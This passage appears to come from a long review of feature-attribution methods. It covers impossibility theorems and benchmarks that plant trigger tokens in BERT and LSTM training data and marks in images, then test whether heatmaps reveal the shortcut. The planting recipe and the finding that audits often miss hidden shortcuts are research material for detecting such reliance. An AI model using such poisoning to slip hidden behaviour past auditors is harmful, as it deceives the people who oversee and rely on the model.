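| \|x − 0.5\| | 0 | 1 | +0.10 |

The last row matters most to someone checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature. Near the input, the output changes by the same amount as the feature, even though the score of 0 looks like proof that the model ignores the feature.

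The problem extends to models with many features when a method also satisfies linearity. Here, linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Together with completeness, this fixes the score of feature j at fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. In a sum of a hundred such functions, a developer could therefore replace one x with 3x − 2x² and reverse the model's response to that feature without changing any of the hundred scores.

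### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) generalized this observation in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* by treating the reading of an attribution as a statistical test. The user picks an input x, a feature j and a radius δ, and asks how the model behaves as feature j moves between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. Someone who suspects that an image classifier relies on a watermark would test the null hypothesis that the output is constant over that range against the alternative that it varies noticeably. Someone who wants a better outcome would test whether the output increases or decreases. The user sees only the attribution, so a test is any rule that converts the attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

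Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects it when it is false. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A biased coin that rejects 30% of the time, whatever the model, has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any test that uses only its output,

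specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such test can guarantee better results than a coin. The main assumption is that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, which holds for neural networks built from the common ReLU unit. The two probabilities are guarantees over all these models, so each refers to the least favourable model for the test.

The proof constructs two models with the same attribution, one that satisfies the null hypothesis and one that violates it. Each model can behave in any way inside the range. Outside the range, the proof bends each function until the difference between its values at the input and the baseline equals a chosen score, which can be any number but is the same for both models. If the test rejects with probability p when given that attribution, its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p, so their sum is at most 1. This construction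 requires at least part of the baseline to lie outside the range. If the range included a single baseline, a one-feature score would directly measure a change within the range.

Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. It does not concern disagreement between methods. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, all complete and linear methods with the same baseline give identical scores, and those scores can still fail to reveal the direction of a change. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless describe the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement unavoidable. The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because both are complete and linear, yet *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Caraker and colleagues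 do prove that a list of requirements is impossible to meet, but their result is about rankings. When features are collinear, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the failure in the worst-case theorem also occurs in ordinary networks. They repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy on real data, including a table of wine quality and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then used SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores to infer whether the output was increasing or decreasing in a feature, and whether it was flat or varying, and compared the answers with the networks' actual behavior. The pairs of sensitivity and specificity were close to those of random guessing. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because the cases were unbalanced. If the output increases in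 80% of cases, always answering "increasing" is right 80% of the time. The failure therefore occurs in ordinary trained networks as well as in functions designed to cause it, though these experiments don't test other uses of the scores, such as dividing the output among the features.

### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a simpler approach, which is to run the model on changed inputs. For one particular change, a single run is enough, as in the opening example. To find out whether the output is constant over a range, the user draws random values of the feature from that range and runs the model on each. If the output is constant, every run returns the original value, so the test never wrongly rejects and its specificity is 1. If it is not constant, suppose each run has probability q of landing where the output differs. After n runs the sensitivity is

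1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.02, 150 runs detect the variation about 95% of the time. A very narrow spike in the model's output would make q tiny, so Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit on how steep the model can be.

The plain gradient works like a query at a point extremely close to the input. It isn't complete, so the theorem does not cover it, but a nonzero gradient gives the correct direction for a small enough change. How small the change must be depends on curvature. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, the gradient's prediction for a step of size d is off by at most βd²/2. For h, β = 4. At x = 1 and d = 0.1, the gradient predicts a change of −0.10 and the true change is −0.12, so the error equals the maximum of 0.02. Larger steps can reverse the sign. At x = 0.5 the slope of h is +1, but raising x to 1 leaves h unchanged and raising it to 1.2 lowers h by 0.28.

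Running the model repeatedly requires access to it, which a bank has and a loan applicant usually does not. The applicant sees only the explanation the bank provides, so it still matters which one the bank chooses and what the applicant can infer from it.

### Each method fits its own neighbourhood

Han and colleagues showed that each method fits its linear model to a different set of altered copies of the input, which is why the methods give such different guidance. The methods also differ in whether they match the outputs on those copies or the slopes.

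| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | vanishingly small random amounts added to the features | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | larger random amounts added to the features | slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | larger random amounts added to the features | outputs |
| Gradient times input | whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | slopes |
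| Integrated Gradients | whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | randomly chosen features switched off | outputs |

On h, the gradient fits a slope of −1 to points very close to the input. Integrated Gradients fits the average slope along the whole path, which is 1. KernelSHAP compares only the two ends of the path and also gives 1. A user can rely on the slope of −1 to predict the effect of a small change and on the score of 1 to predict the effect of removing the feature altogether, but not the other way around.

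Their no-free-lunch theorem, mentioned earlier, makes this precise. Let d be the error that the best available simple model makes at its worst input:

d = min over g of [ max over x of the error of g at x ]

An explanation is one of the simple models, so its error is at least d at some point, and its worst error over any neighbourhood containing that point is also at least d. The straight line closest to h between 0 and 1 is x + 0.25, which misses by 0.25 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. Every other line misses by more than 0.25 somewhere. The tangent at the input, 2 − x, is very accurate near x = 1 but misses by 2 at x = 0. This result is weaker than the impossibility theorem. It guarantees only that an explanation fails somewhere, possibly far from any input the user cares about, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods can fail at the input in question.

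Han and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between methods, which they call model recovery. If the original model is linear, a good method should return that model. Suppose a credit rating is 3 × income − 2 × debt, and an applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 1. The gradient returns the weights (3, −2). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns (6, −2), the weights multiplied by the applicant's values, so it fails the rule. For continuous data, they therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or a version of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication. For features that are either on or off, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For discrete features with more than two values, none of the eight methods satisfies the rule.

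The rule suits someone who asks what would happen if income rose, because the weight of 3 answers that question. To find how much of the rating comes from income, a reader needs the 6 instead. Even a method that satisfies the rule on linear models can still give misleading answers on curved ones.

Han and colleagues also show that the way features are changed can determine which explanation method does best. They explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics, then altered the features that each method ranked least important. A method scored better if the output changed less. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

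### When an explanation is informative

An explanation may still help someone who already knows something about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much prior knowledge this takes in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions the model might be, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and keep those that make the same prediction as the model for the input. They then keep only the functions that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step makes the set less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit randomly assigned labels.

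If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient is not informative, because any candidate function can be altered in a tiny region around the input to have the required gradient without changing its outputs on a sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if the model's slopes are bounded and can't change faster than some limit β. Suppose a user knows that the output at x = 1 is 1, that the gradient there is −1 and that β is at most 4. The output at 1.1 must then lie between 0.88 and 0.92. If β is 400, the output could be anywhere from −1.1 to 2.9. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries, so an explanation can meet the definition and still be nearly useless.

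SHAP follows the same pattern, even though it uses the model's behaviour far from the input. It is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. It is also uninformative for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, although it recovers each feature's contribution exactly in these models. If the function can jump between two inputs, knowing the correct contributions at one is little help in predicting the output at the other.

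One remedy is for the provider to supply a guarantee with the gradient. Günther and colleagues show that, for functions with bounded slopes, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius around the input and a limit on how quickly the gradient changes within it. This limit is in effect β for that area.

A common remedy for SHAP is to plot the scores of many cases instead of relying on one. A follow-up by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, shows how such a plot can mislead. A model predicts heart disease, and a doctor sees that the SHAP score for age rises with age among 50 patients similar to the one in question. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted risk falls when only this patient's age goes up, although the plot would naturally lead the doctor to expect it to rise.

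When features interact, one feature's SHAP score can rise while the model's output falls. For example, the function x₁ − 1.5x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and x₂ held at 1, gives x₁ a score of 0.25x₁ and x₂ a score of −0.75x₁. As x₁ increases, its own score rises, but the score of x₂ falls faster, so their sum, the output −0.5x₁, falls. A plot of the first score alone would show only the increase. This cannot happen if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, because changing one feature then leaves the other scores unchanged, and the plot follows the model's response exactly. Even then, a single point on the plot does not show the slope.

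Günther and colleagues propose that providers issue an "explanation card" with the scores. To make the card for the heart model, the provider varies age for every patient in the neighbourhood, runs the model each time, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes as a band around the plot. The doctor can use the plot to predict the effect of age only if the band is narrow. The provider has access to the model, so it can do the repeated runs that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

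### Is there a correct explanation?

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods differ, the question of which is correct is "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is fair if nobody has said what the explanation is for. The scores of +0.5 and −0.33 for x₁ both follow from their definitions, and nothing in the model makes one of them its real explanation. But choosing axioms doesn't resolve the matter, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients share completeness and linearity, and a user can't tell from either property whether to raise x₁.

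Stating a concrete task resolves the disagreement. Bilodeau and colleagues hold that understanding a model is not well defined without one. If the task is to predict whether the output would rise when x₁ goes from 1 to 1.1 and x₂ stays at 1, the answer is no, so SHAP's positive sign is wrong as a prediction of that change.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) object to explanation methods that define the problem they solve. They point out that the original LIME paper does not define which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm serves as the definition of importance. They want researchers to define the problem first, and they expect different uses to need different definitions of correctness.

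One of their examples shows how specific the task has to be. A measurement x₁ equals the quantity of interest y minus an unrelated disturbance x₂, and a model recovers y by returning x₁ + x₂. Whether x₂ matters depends on what is meant by the question. If someone increases x₂ in the input and leaves x₁ alone, the output rises by 1 for each unit, as the gradient indicates. If the disturbance grows in the real world, x₁ falls by the same amount and the output doesn't change. And if a scientist wants to know whether x₂ is associated with y, it isn't, although the gradient gives x₂ as much weight as x₁.

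In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define a complete task by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the value of each action in each state. A doctor deciding on a biopsy, for example, has two actions and two states, disease or no disease. The value of an explanation is how much it improves such decisions. An ideal reasoner who already had all the model's inputs would gain nothing from it, because the explanation is computed from those inputs and the prediction. It can therefore help only by letting people use information they would otherwise miss. This is a demanding standard, and Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which adding explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions with AI.

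When users can't name one task, Guo and colleagues suggest evaluating an explanation over a whole class of decision problems. Günther and colleagues argue that their criterion needs no task, since no presentation or later analysis can restore information that an explanation lacks. But their definition counts only what an explanation reveals about the model's outputs on other inputs from the data. By that standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even though a nonzero gradient correctly gives a direction in which a small enough change to the input raises the output. So their criterion also depends on a purpose, which is to learn how the model treats other cases.

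## Text and image classifiers with a planted shortcut

Developers can train BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four methods to explain one prediction by such a model, and the methods disagreed about the word "eastwood". The gradient gave it the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model had learned to link certain names with good or bad reviews could not tell from these scores whether the prediction supported that suspicion.

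Some of these results may be compatible. The gradient score here is unsigned, so it ranks words by how strongly they affect the output in either direction. LIME and gradient times input give signed scores, so they rank the words that count most against the prediction last. A word that counts heavily against the prediction could therefore come first in the gradient ranking and last in the other two. But this doesn't explain the middling score from Integrated Gradients, which is also signed.

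Nobody knows which words BERT relied on when it classified an ordinary review, so such a review cannot be used to test which explanation is right. Bastings and colleagues therefore trained models on data in which they had planted a rule.

### Planting a rule in text

Text classifiers often learn rules that nobody intended. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". They call this a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but will probably fail when the data change slightly.

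Their protocol starts with a type of shortcut that a developer would like to detect. They used three, all built from invented words, or tokens, that never occur in the original data:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1 |
| Token in context | #0 or #1 fixes the label, but only if another special token is also present |
| Ordered pair | both tokens are present, and the first one fixes the label |

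To make a training example, they took a random text from the real data, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule, whatever the text said. These examples made the training set 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some of the real texts and kept their labels, so that a model could not rely on one token alone.

They then trained one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and tested both on new examples that all contained the shortcut. The BERT models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. The LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, was right at least 99.8% of the time. The models trained without the shortcut were right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict these labels,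 so a model with nearly perfect accuracy must have used the shortcut tokens.

The last step is to explain the predictions and check whether the shortcut tokens rank highest. Precision is the share of the top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the other rules. A method that ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other tenth has a precision of 0.5.

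### Which methods found the tokens

Bastings and colleagues planted each rule in three datasets: short sentences from film reviews, full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. This gave nine combinations of rule and dataset for each network. The table shows the lowest and highest precision across them.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
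| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, special-token baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

For BERT, the gradient's L2 norm was clearly the best choice and gradient times input was poor. For the LSTM, gradient times input had higher precision than the L2 norm in seven of the nine settings, the same in one and lower in one. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

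A good result on an easy rule also did not reliably predict a good result on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input had perfect precision for the single token in all three datasets, but only 0.35 for the token in context in full reviews. LIME's lowest score across the 18 settings was 0.59, higher than the lowest score of any other method in the table, although another method often beat it in individual settings.

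Some of the largest differences came from settings within one method. A network represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the analyst has to reduce to one score. If the gradient is (3, −4) for one word and (0.2, 0.2) for another, the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) gives scores of 5 and about 0.28, so the first word ranks higher. The mean gives −0.5 and 0.2, so the second word ranks higher, because the large entries for the first word partly cancel. Another study from about the same time used the mean and found planted single tokens only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute that low rate to using the mean.

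The baseline made just as much difference to Integrated Gradients. For the single token in full reviews, the method's precision on BERT was 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, 0.99 with BERT's mask token (a placeholder for a hidden word) and 0.28 with its padding token (a filler for short texts). On the toxicity data, with the mask token as baseline, explaining the probability instead of the raw score lowered precision for the single token from 0.69 to 0.28. Increasing the number of steps used to approximate the integral from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, so poor approximation does not explain these results.

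With the zero baseline, Integrated Gradients had the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine settings. This is surprising for a curved function, since the two methods gave very different scores in the first worked example. A likely reason is that BERT rescales its word vectors to a standard size before processing them. Shrinking the vectors towards zero would then change the output very little until the end of the path, and averaging the gradients along it would add almost nothing. Extra computation did help LIME, whose precision on BERT for the ordered pair in full reviews was 0.71 with 3,000 altered copies and 0.44 with 100.

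For the developer with the film review, these results make "eastwood" a good candidate for a word that BERT relied on, though the gradient's norm doesn't show which way the word pushed the prediction. Running the model again without the word would test that. The results come from one training run per setting, on English texts with two classes, and both networks are tiny by today's standards, so the results don't show which method works best on a current language model.

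### Planted marks in photographs and X-rays

Planting a shortcut in an image classifier takes care, because the network can ignore it. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects onto photographs of scenes and expected certain objects to receive credit because they were correlated with the scene. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) objected that a network could classify the scene from the background alone. In another dataset, of dogs and birds, the background was supposed to be the correct explanation. They found that a network could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so an attribution that highlighted the animal might have been correct.

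To make the other evidence useless, they took photographs of two similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then altered only the images with a positive label. The alteration was a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, or a stripe with shifted colours or random noise. A network that used only the bird would be right half the time. Of the 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, a level they could not have reached without using the planted artefact.

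Nearly all the attribution in those networks should therefore fall within the altered area. SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69%, but a random heatmap would have scored 40% because the altered areas covered an average of 40% of the image. No method came consistently close to 100%, and most were no better on conspicuous artefacts than on faint ones.

The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. The absence of a watermark can be a legitimate reason for a prediction. If only positive images have a watermark, a network can classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing. A correct heatmap would then mark the place where the watermark could have been. Zhou and colleagues count marking that place as correct and criticise earlier benchmarks for penalising it.

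They also tested attention weights, which some researchers read as a measure of each word's importance. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network learned the rule with over 97% accuracy, but the articles received 8.6% of its attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

The opposite error is to highlight an artefact that the network ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested for both errors in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one task, networks estimated age from X-rays of hands, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the images of children before puberty. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty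 group. They kept networks as examples of reliance if more than 85% of the X-rays moved, and as normal networks if fewer than 10% did.

The researchers then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a visual similarity score with a maximum of 1. One of the methods, guided backpropagation, is a variant of the gradient.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
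|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps resembled the ideal one almost as closely when the network ignored the tag as when it used the tag. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network used it. When the planted signal was a blurred background, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

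Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants did not conclusively reject the faulty networks with any type of explanation. Among those who had been warned, only participants who used TCAV rejected them conclusively. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes. Warned participants who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the faulty networks a median rating of 3 out of 5.

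Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute part of this evidence in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In a simple test with drawn shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the similarity measure and ideal heatmaps scored 1, so a high score can mean very little. As an alternative, they trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap which group a network belonged to. Given Integrated Gradients heatmaps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time for one set of images and 99 to 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

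In the second set, the classifier was nearly always right, even for images that did not contain the artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. These heatmaps evidently contain information about the shortcut, although people see nothing unusual in them. However, the classifier had learned from heatmaps of 140 networks, half of them with the same artefact. An auditor who doesn't know what the shortcut is has no such examples, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that people miss unknown shortcuts.

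### The truth about the data and the truth about the model

Planting a rule in the data doesn't guarantee a model will learn it. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) points to experiments in which networks did not use the important features researchers had put into synthetic data. An attribution that correctly described such a network would fail the benchmark. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) therefore favors taking the correct answer from a model that people can read directly, such as a linear one. That removes doubt about what the model learned, but it tests the methods on simpler models than they were designed for.

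An explanation can be true to the data, showing which features are related to the label, or true to the model, showing which features the model's output depends on. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. If SHAP replaces the values of absent features without regard to the other features, body mass index scores zero, which is true to the model. If SHAP conditions on the known features, body mass index receives credit because it is correlated with features the model uses.

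A model can also depend on a feature that has no relation to the label, like the disturbance in the previous section that a model used to correct a measurement. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out this case for two features. The first, x₁, is the label plus noise, and the second, x₂, is only noise. If the two noises have the same spread and a correlation of c, the best linear classifier is proportional to

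f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − c·x₂

With c = 0.5, the gradient for x₂ is −0.5, although x₂ alone does not help predict the label. Wilming and colleagues count this as an error because they propose that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label. One method that passes their test uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. If each noise term has a variance of 1, the covariance for x₂ is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. But raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 0.5, so the zero would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model works. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) applies a similar definition to images that contain shapes like Tetris pieces, and treats the location of the shapes as the correct explanation.

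Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. Someone refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the bank's model, while a biologist who trains a model to find which genes affect the response to a drug needs one that is true to the data. The researchers simulated the drug case with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response, and a linear model that used few genes. SHAP found more of the 40 when it conditioned on known features, because it then gave credit to informative genes that the model had left out.

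For loans, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values and measured the fall in predicted risk. SHAP with overwriting did better, but that was almost certain in advance. In a linear model, this method's score for a feature is the coefficient times the feature's distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test measures. The result therefore gives no independent reason to prefer the method.

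A developer looking for shortcuts needs to know which features the model uses. The studies by Bastings and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues are useful because they let us determine this. Only the planted feature predicts the label in their data, and their models predict the label almost perfectly, so the models must be using that feature.

### Synthetic benchmarks of 2026

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes. The benchmark counts all the pixels of a shape as the correct explanation, but these results don't show that the networks used the whole shape. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a heatmap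 that marked only that corner would then be correct but lose points.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) measure the correct answer on the trained model instead. They remove one part, such as a wing, from the silhouette of an artificial bird and record the change in the model's output. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered images resembled ones the model was trained on. They apply the same idea to tables and to time series made by tracing the birds' outlines. The model's accuracy matters less here, because even a mistaken prediction depends on some parts more than others.

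None of the nine methods they tested did best on all three kinds of data. RISE, which hides random stretches of the input, did best on time series, and the gradient did best on tables. On the silhouettes, the best method depended on how they compared the heatmaps with the measured effects. Integrated Gradients tied for the highest similarity score (0.38), and LIME had the lowest (0.29). On a measure of how well a heatmap separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, LIME scored highest at 0.93, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.51, close to chance.

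The result for tables follows largely from how the correct answer was defined. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues divided the range of each feature into 100 steps, lowered the feature by one step and recorded the change in output. This measure is nearly a gradient, and the gradient method's similarity to it was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.60 for KernelSHAP. Another method could have scored highest if they had removed the whole feature. In the first worked example, the gradient gave the right answer for small changes and occlusion gave it for removing a feature. Measuring the correct answer on the model avoids having to guess what the model learned, but someone still has to decide which change to measure.

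### From planted rules to natural ones

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that a method that does best on planted shortcuts may not do best on natural ones. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that such tests cover only the kinds of rule that researchers can induce. The tokens #0 and #1 never occur in ordinary reviews, and they determine the label. An actor's name in a real review might only make a positive label somewhat more likely, and the model would combine it with other evidence.

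With mixed evidence, even the correct answer becomes less definite. Zhou and colleagues examined this by keeping each original label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. The bird alone then allows an accuracy of at most r, while the planted artefact still allows an accuracy of 1. To divide the credit, they applied the averaging rule behind SHAP to accuracy. Guessing gives 0.5. If the bird alone gives r, the artefact adds 0.5 when it comes first and 1 − r when it comes second, and the bird adds r − 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. As shares of the total, these averages are

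artefact: 1.5 − r, bird: r − 0.5

At r = 0.8, the artefact should receive at least 70% of the credit, and more if the network makes less use of the bird. The share of credit SHAP gave a watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but not even SHAP showed this pattern for the other artefacts. The 70% figure also depends on a particular way of dividing credit, so it can't serve as a neutral standard for methods that define a contribution differently.

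In the text experiments, the best method for BERT was often a bad one for the LSTM, and perfect precision on one-token shortcuts did not carry over to two-token shortcuts. Since results often didn't transfer even between two networks trained on the same reviews, there is little reason to expect them to hold for a different model with an unplanned shortcut.

Auditors can test explanation methods by planting the kind of rule they suspect, so they don't need a method that works best in every case. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model. Developers train similar models that are certain to use a known feature, then check whether the planned method highlights it. An auditor who thinks an X-ray classifier might rely on marks in the image could train the same kind of network to rely on planted marks of several sizes and positions. The results of Adebayo and colleagues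 suggest also testing the method on networks that ignore the marks, to see how often it raises a false alarm.

This answers the objection well when the auditor can describe the suspected rule and has the data to train new models. A failed dry run is more informative than a successful one, because a method that misses an obvious mark is unlikely to reveal a subtle one. Success shows only that the method can work on a similar network.

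An auditor who suspects one particular mark can test for it more directly than with a heatmap, by adding the mark to ordinary X-rays and counting the changed predictions, as Adebayo and colleagues did to sort their networks. This measures how much the model depends on the mark. Attributions are more useful when the auditor suspects a kind of rule but not the specific one, for example that some word decides the label. A method that has passed the dry run can reduce thousands of words to a short list, and the auditor can then test each word by running the model with and without it. If nobody has thought of a kind of shortcut, such as a slight blur in the background, the auditor wouldn't know to plant it, and a heatmap with nothing suspicious in it is no evidence that the model is sound.

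## Attention rollout and gradient heatmaps on silicon wafers

Chip makers test every chip on a silicon wafer and record the results as a map of passes and failures. The failures often form a pattern, such as a ring, a scratch or a cluster in the centre, which helps engineers trace a fault in production. Neural networks can sort the maps by pattern, and engineers use heatmaps to check whether a network relied on the defect or on something irrelevant.

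Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied two heatmap methods, attention rollout and Grad-CAM, to the same network. On a standard test, rollout did far better than a random heatmap and Grad-CAM did no better than one. But the results can depend on how the tester erases parts of the image.

### Attention rollout

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. Each layer updates every token using information from all the tokens, and attention weights set how much each one contributes. One extra token stands for the whole image, and the network computes its prediction from that token's final state.

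Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to estimate how much of each original token reached a later one. Write A for a layer's attention matrix. Row i holds the weights that token i gives to all the tokens, and they sum to 1. (A layer has several sets of weights, called heads, and rollout usually averages them.) Each layer also adds a token's old state to the information it collects. Rollout represents this by mixing A in equal parts with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the L layers together:

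Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Take two tokens and two layers with the same attention weights in both. Token 1 gives 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to token 2, and token 2 gives 0.2 to token 1 and 0.8 to itself. The rows of A are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), so the rows of Â are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The first row of R then gives the sources of token 1's final state:

from token 1: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

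from token 2: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34

Each product corresponds to one route through the layers. For example, 0.2 × 0.1 represents information that went from token 1 to token 2 in the first layer and back to token 1 in the second.

The equal mix with the identity is an assumption, and it changes the ranking in this example. Without it, the same multiplication gives 0.44 and 0.56, so token 2 comes first. In a real network, the true proportions depend on how large the old state is relative to the information added to it.

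Rollout also ignores what the tokens pass on. Token 1 actually collects 0.6v₁ + 0.4v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are vectors that the layer computes from the two tokens. If v₂ is zero in both layers, token 2 passes on nothing, yet rollout still gives it 0.34. (Deleting token 2 could still change the output, because the weights must sum to 1 and token 1 would then give more weight to itself.)

Attention weights have no sign. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model rated the review negative, and the attention weights could not show that the praise counted against that prediction. To see how often this matters, Liu and colleagues removed the feature with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the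 direction that the score implied. On three datasets, raw attention failed this check in 28 to 40% of cases, while attention multiplied by its gradient, which does have a sign, failed in 2 to 6%. Rollout scores cannot be negative either, and they are the same whichever class the user asks about.

In their own experiments, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the prediction. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a larger model that classified the sentiment of texts, they compared rollout with gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13. They warn that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

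Rollout came out of a dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. According to Liu and colleagues, two 2019 papers, one by Jain and Wallace and one by Serrano and Smith, reported that inputs with large attention weights often had little importance for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the experiments were flawed and that attention can be a faithful explanation in certain cases. Abnar and Zuidema accepted that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, but thought the weights could still be useful once traced back to the input.

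### Grad-CAM, RISE and the deletion test

Grad-CAM is designed for convolutional networks, which compute feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image various patterns occur. For feature maps F₁, F₂, … in a late layer and a class score y, it computes

wₖ = average of ∂y/∂Fₖ over all positions in the grid

heatmap = max(0, w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …)

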